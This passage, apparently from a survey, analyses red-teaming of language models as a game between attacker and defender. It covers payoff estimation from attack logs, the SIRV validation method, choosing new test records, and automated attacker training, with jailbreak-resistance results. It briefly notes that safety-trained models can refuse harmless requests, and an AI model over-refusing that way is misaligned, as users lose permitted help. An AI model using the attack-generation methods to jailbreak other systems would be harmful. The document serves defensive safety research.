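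If the log has no records of the joint action, it can't be used to correct the model. In Cui and Du's game, the additive model would estimate a2's worst-case payoff as 0.50, but the true value is 0 or 0.75. Abe and Kaneko exclude such cases by assuming that w stays below some limit for every policy pair in the class. If the class contains all policies, this amounts to full coverage. A weaker condition might be enough, because the estimate needs only the payoffs when one player departs from the pair being evaluated, but their theorem doesn't establish this.

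Under their assumptions, the error shrinks as 1/√n. They tested several estimators on rock-paper-scissors, played once or twice, with the second round's payoffs depending on the first round's result. The table shows the root mean square error over 100 trials.

| Estimator | One round, 250 games | One round, 1,000 games | Two rounds, 250 games | Two rounds, 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted records only | 0.085 | 0.044 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
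| Model only | 0.005 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Combined, weights for whole games | 0.004 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Combined, weights for situations | 0.005 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 | 4.4 |

The errors in the one-round game are tiny, probably because its payoffs are fixed and a model can be exact once the log contains all nine joint actions. The errors for the two games aren't on a common scale, but the one-round game clearly makes the method look better than it is. The two-round game has five states and 45 combinations of state and joint action, and its errors were still substantial after 1,000 games.

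These estimates, like BCEL's guarantee, cover only opponents in the chosen class, so they can be too low if that class omits the most damaging attack.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) trains the policy with a loss that cancels the leading effect of payoff errors on regularised exploitability, so only higher-order terms remain. This makes a learner less sensitive to noisy payoffs but can't supply missing ones.

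### Testing models on departures

An evaluation that relies on a fitted model is only as accurate as the model's predictions for departures, and ordinary held-out error may not show how accurate those are. Selective Interaction-Rank Validation (SIRV), the method in Wang and colleagues' *Rank Without an Oracle*, tests those predictions directly. It applies to one-shot games with finitely many actions and requires independent records with known logging probabilities, but it doesn't assume that any candidate model is correct.

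SIRV works as follows:

1. Split the log in half. On the first half, fit one model for each interaction rank, the number of players whose actions can appear together in a term of the payoff.
2. Find a coarse correlated equilibrium of each fitted game and mix it equally with the logged play. This gives one candidate way of playing for each model.
3. List the situations that each candidate produces, both as it stands and with any one player replaced by someone who always picks the same action.
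4. On the second half of the log, estimate every model's squared error on every item in the list, with an upper and lower limit.
5. Select no model if the logging probabilities exclude any listed situation or if the limits are too far apart. Otherwise, choose the simplest model whose worst upper limit is close to the best.

Every model is tested on the whole list, so a model can't win by producing a candidate it happens to predict easily. With three players, two actions each and three models, the list has 21 items.

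SIRV also produces a certificate, an upper bound on what any player could gain by departing from the selected candidate:

gain ≤ predicted gain + √(error on the candidate's play) + √(error on one-player replacements).

For each of the two errors, the certificate uses the largest upper limit across all players. Because it takes the square roots of the squared errors, they must be very small for the certificate to be small. If the predicted gain is 0.01 and both squared errors are at most 0.01, the certificate is 0.21. Reducing it to 0.05 with the same predicted gain would require squared errors of at most 0.0004.

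In simulations with payoffs between 0 and 1, the median certificate was 0.27 and all were above 0.05, even though the games had only eight joint actions and the logs held between 20,000 and 320,000 records. The true gain was typically about 28% of the certificate, so conservative bounds accounted for much of the certificate's size. In a harder test with noisier payoffs and no correct model among the candidates, the median certificate rose to 0.40.

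Testing on departures also led to slightly better choices in games with three-way interactions, where it lowered the average gain from departing by 0.005 compared with using ordinary held-out error. It made no difference in simpler games. A version that used plain estimates without limits lowered the average by 0.010, but it gives no certificate.

A developer would have trouble applying SIRV to red-teaming logs. When people choose their own attacks, nobody knows the logging probabilities.

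### Choosing the next records

If the developer can collect new data, the obvious step is to test the current defender against every attack. Suppose each player has ten actions and the current defender always plays a1. Testing it against all ten attacks fills one row of the payoff table, or 10 of 100 cells. At 100 records per cell, this takes 1,000 records.

Now suppose the tests show that b7 does serious damage to a1, so the developer switches to a2. The a1 row has no data on how a2 fares against any attack, so the developer has to fill the a2 row too. Testing three candidates this way takes 30 cells, and testing all ten takes the whole table. A mixture of candidates whose rows are already full needs no new records.

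The developer can save records by trying the other nine defender actions against b7 before choosing a new candidate. If a2 does best, filling the rest of its row takes another nine cells, for a total of 28. If b7 is also the worst attack against a2, then (a2, b7) is an equilibrium and the search is over. The 28 cells include the 19 in the equilibrium's cross, which is made up of row a2 and column b7.

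Within a row, the most useful records are those of the attack that limits the guarantee. Here the margin is again 1/√n:

| Attack on the current defender | Records | Average payoff | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| b2 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| b3 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The defender is guaranteed only 0.45, because of b2. With 84 more records of b2 and the same average, the guarantee would rise to 0.60, whereas 84 more records of b1 would leave it at 0.45.

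*Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) applies this idea to a learner that can play a game repeatedly in a simulator. Unexplored parts of the game keep their widest possible payoff limits. After each playthrough, the learner narrows the limits along the path it took and can use the results to choose its next path. At any time, the remaining limits give a bound on the duality gap. In experiments, the learner obtained useful bounds after exploring a small fraction of the game.

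This doesn't always work. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, shows that in some families of games, no small part of the game is enough for even an approximate guarantee. The simulator also lists the legal actions at every position it reaches, so the learner knows which branches it hasn't explored. A red-teamer has no such list and must search for new attacks as well as test known ones.

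### Combining old and new records

Hybrid reinforcement learning studies how to use a log when new data is also available. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid RL*, define the setting as an offline dataset plus the ability to interact with the real environment. The theory so far is mostly about one player, and its results depend on what the log covers:

- *Policy Finetuning* (2021) considers a learner with access to a policy close to the optimal one. In the worst case, the best approach is either to collect data with that policy and learn offline, or to ignore it and explore from scratch. Combining the two helps when the policy gives good coverage only up to a certain step.
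- Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023) give a three-stage method that needs fewer records than either purely offline or purely online learning. It doesn't need payoffs while it collects new data.
- *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (2024) simply adds the log to an exploring learner's memory. The bound on the learner's losses splits into a part for situations the log covers well and a part for those it must explore. The learner doesn't need to know which are which.

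Old data can also make a guarantee worse. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) points out that the bound for Song and colleagues' hybrid Q-learning grows with the log's coverage coefficient, so if coverage is poor, it can be worse than the bound for learning without the log.

These results apply most directly to searching for attacks on a fixed defender, which is a one-player problem. The attacker can start from a log of old attacks and explore where the log has little data. There seems to be no comparable theory for games in which both sides keep changing. These games are harder because each change in the defender also changes which attacks are worth recording.

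### Renewing attacks as the defender changes

An attacker trained against a fixed defender can settle on one style, so using it to extend a log may add little variety. In the self-play study by Liu and colleagues, an attacker trained this way used a single tactic from a list of 35 for 86.3% of its attacks, even when the researchers gave it varied starting requests. Its attacks were only as varied as an even mix of 1.9 tactics.

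At that point, collecting more attacks barely improves coverage. The other 34 tactics share 13.7% of the log, so at least one of them makes up no more than 0.4%. An attacker who always used that tactic would have a coverage ratio of about 250 or more.

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to settle on one attack even when it is working correctly, because some single attack is always a best response to a fixed defender. This makes it useful for measuring that defender's exploitability but poor at building a varied log.

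Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, deal with this by training the defender after each round to refuse the successful attacks found so far, which removes the attacker's reward for repeating them. They also reset the attacker to its original state so that it doesn't keep returning to the kinds of attack it learned earlier. The final defender trains on attacks from all rounds together. Pooling them matters because a defender trained only on the latest attacks could forget how to handle earlier ones.

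The experiments tested the method on four small language models, with another model judging whether each response was harmful. The main baseline, GFlowNet, trains the attacker to sample many kinds of successful attack instead of only the most successful, but keeps the defender fixed. Every reinforcement learning method could test the same number of attacks during training.

| Source of the attacks used in safety training | Test attacks resisted |
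|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% |
| Attacker imitating a few known examples | 52.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for novelty | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet, fixed defender | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet, defender updated each round | 99.7% |

Attacks from the updated version succeeded 31.28% of the time against defenders trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against defenders trained on the updated version's attacks. The updates added about 6% to the 22.6 hours needed to train the attacker. Training on attacks collected against one small model also helped nine other models, which then resisted at least 97% of test attacks.

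These results strongly suggest that updating the defender produces a better training set, but they don't measure the final defender's exploitability. The test attacks came from the methods in the comparison, including Active Attacks, and no attacker was trained against the finished defender. The researchers also checked that the defender kept its general abilities, but their six tests don't measure unnecessary refusals, a likely side effect of training on refusals.

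Liu and colleagues instead update the attacker and defender continuously, using one model for both roles. The attacker's range rose from the equivalent of 1.9 equally common tactics to 4.6, and no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. This is a clear improvement, but the range is still narrow for a list of 35 tactics. Training took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender on fixed attacks.

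More varied attacks didn't always produce a safer defender. In one version of self-play, the players couldn't reason privately before acting, and the attacks were less varied than with any other method. The table shows how often the resulting 14B models gave harmful responses:

| Test | Self-play with private reasoning | Self-play without it |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 27.2% | 30.8% |
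| DAN | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| HarmBench | 4.6% | 3.1% |

The version with less varied attacks did better on two tests and worse on the other two. Some Llama models trained without private reasoning also refused far more harmless requests, so their safety scores alone would be misleading.

Variety is difficult to measure. Yun and colleagues found that attacks could look diverse by a standard measure of text similarity while concentrating on a few categories of harm, so they also measured how widely the attacks were spread across categories. By their measures, diversity grew with each round but levelled off after five. This could mean that few kinds of attack remained, or that this attacker couldn't find the rest. An attacker based on a larger model succeeded in 97% of its attempts instead of 87%, so the results of a search depend on the attacker used. A developer whose log has stopped growing more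 varied should try a different attacker before concluding that the log is complete.
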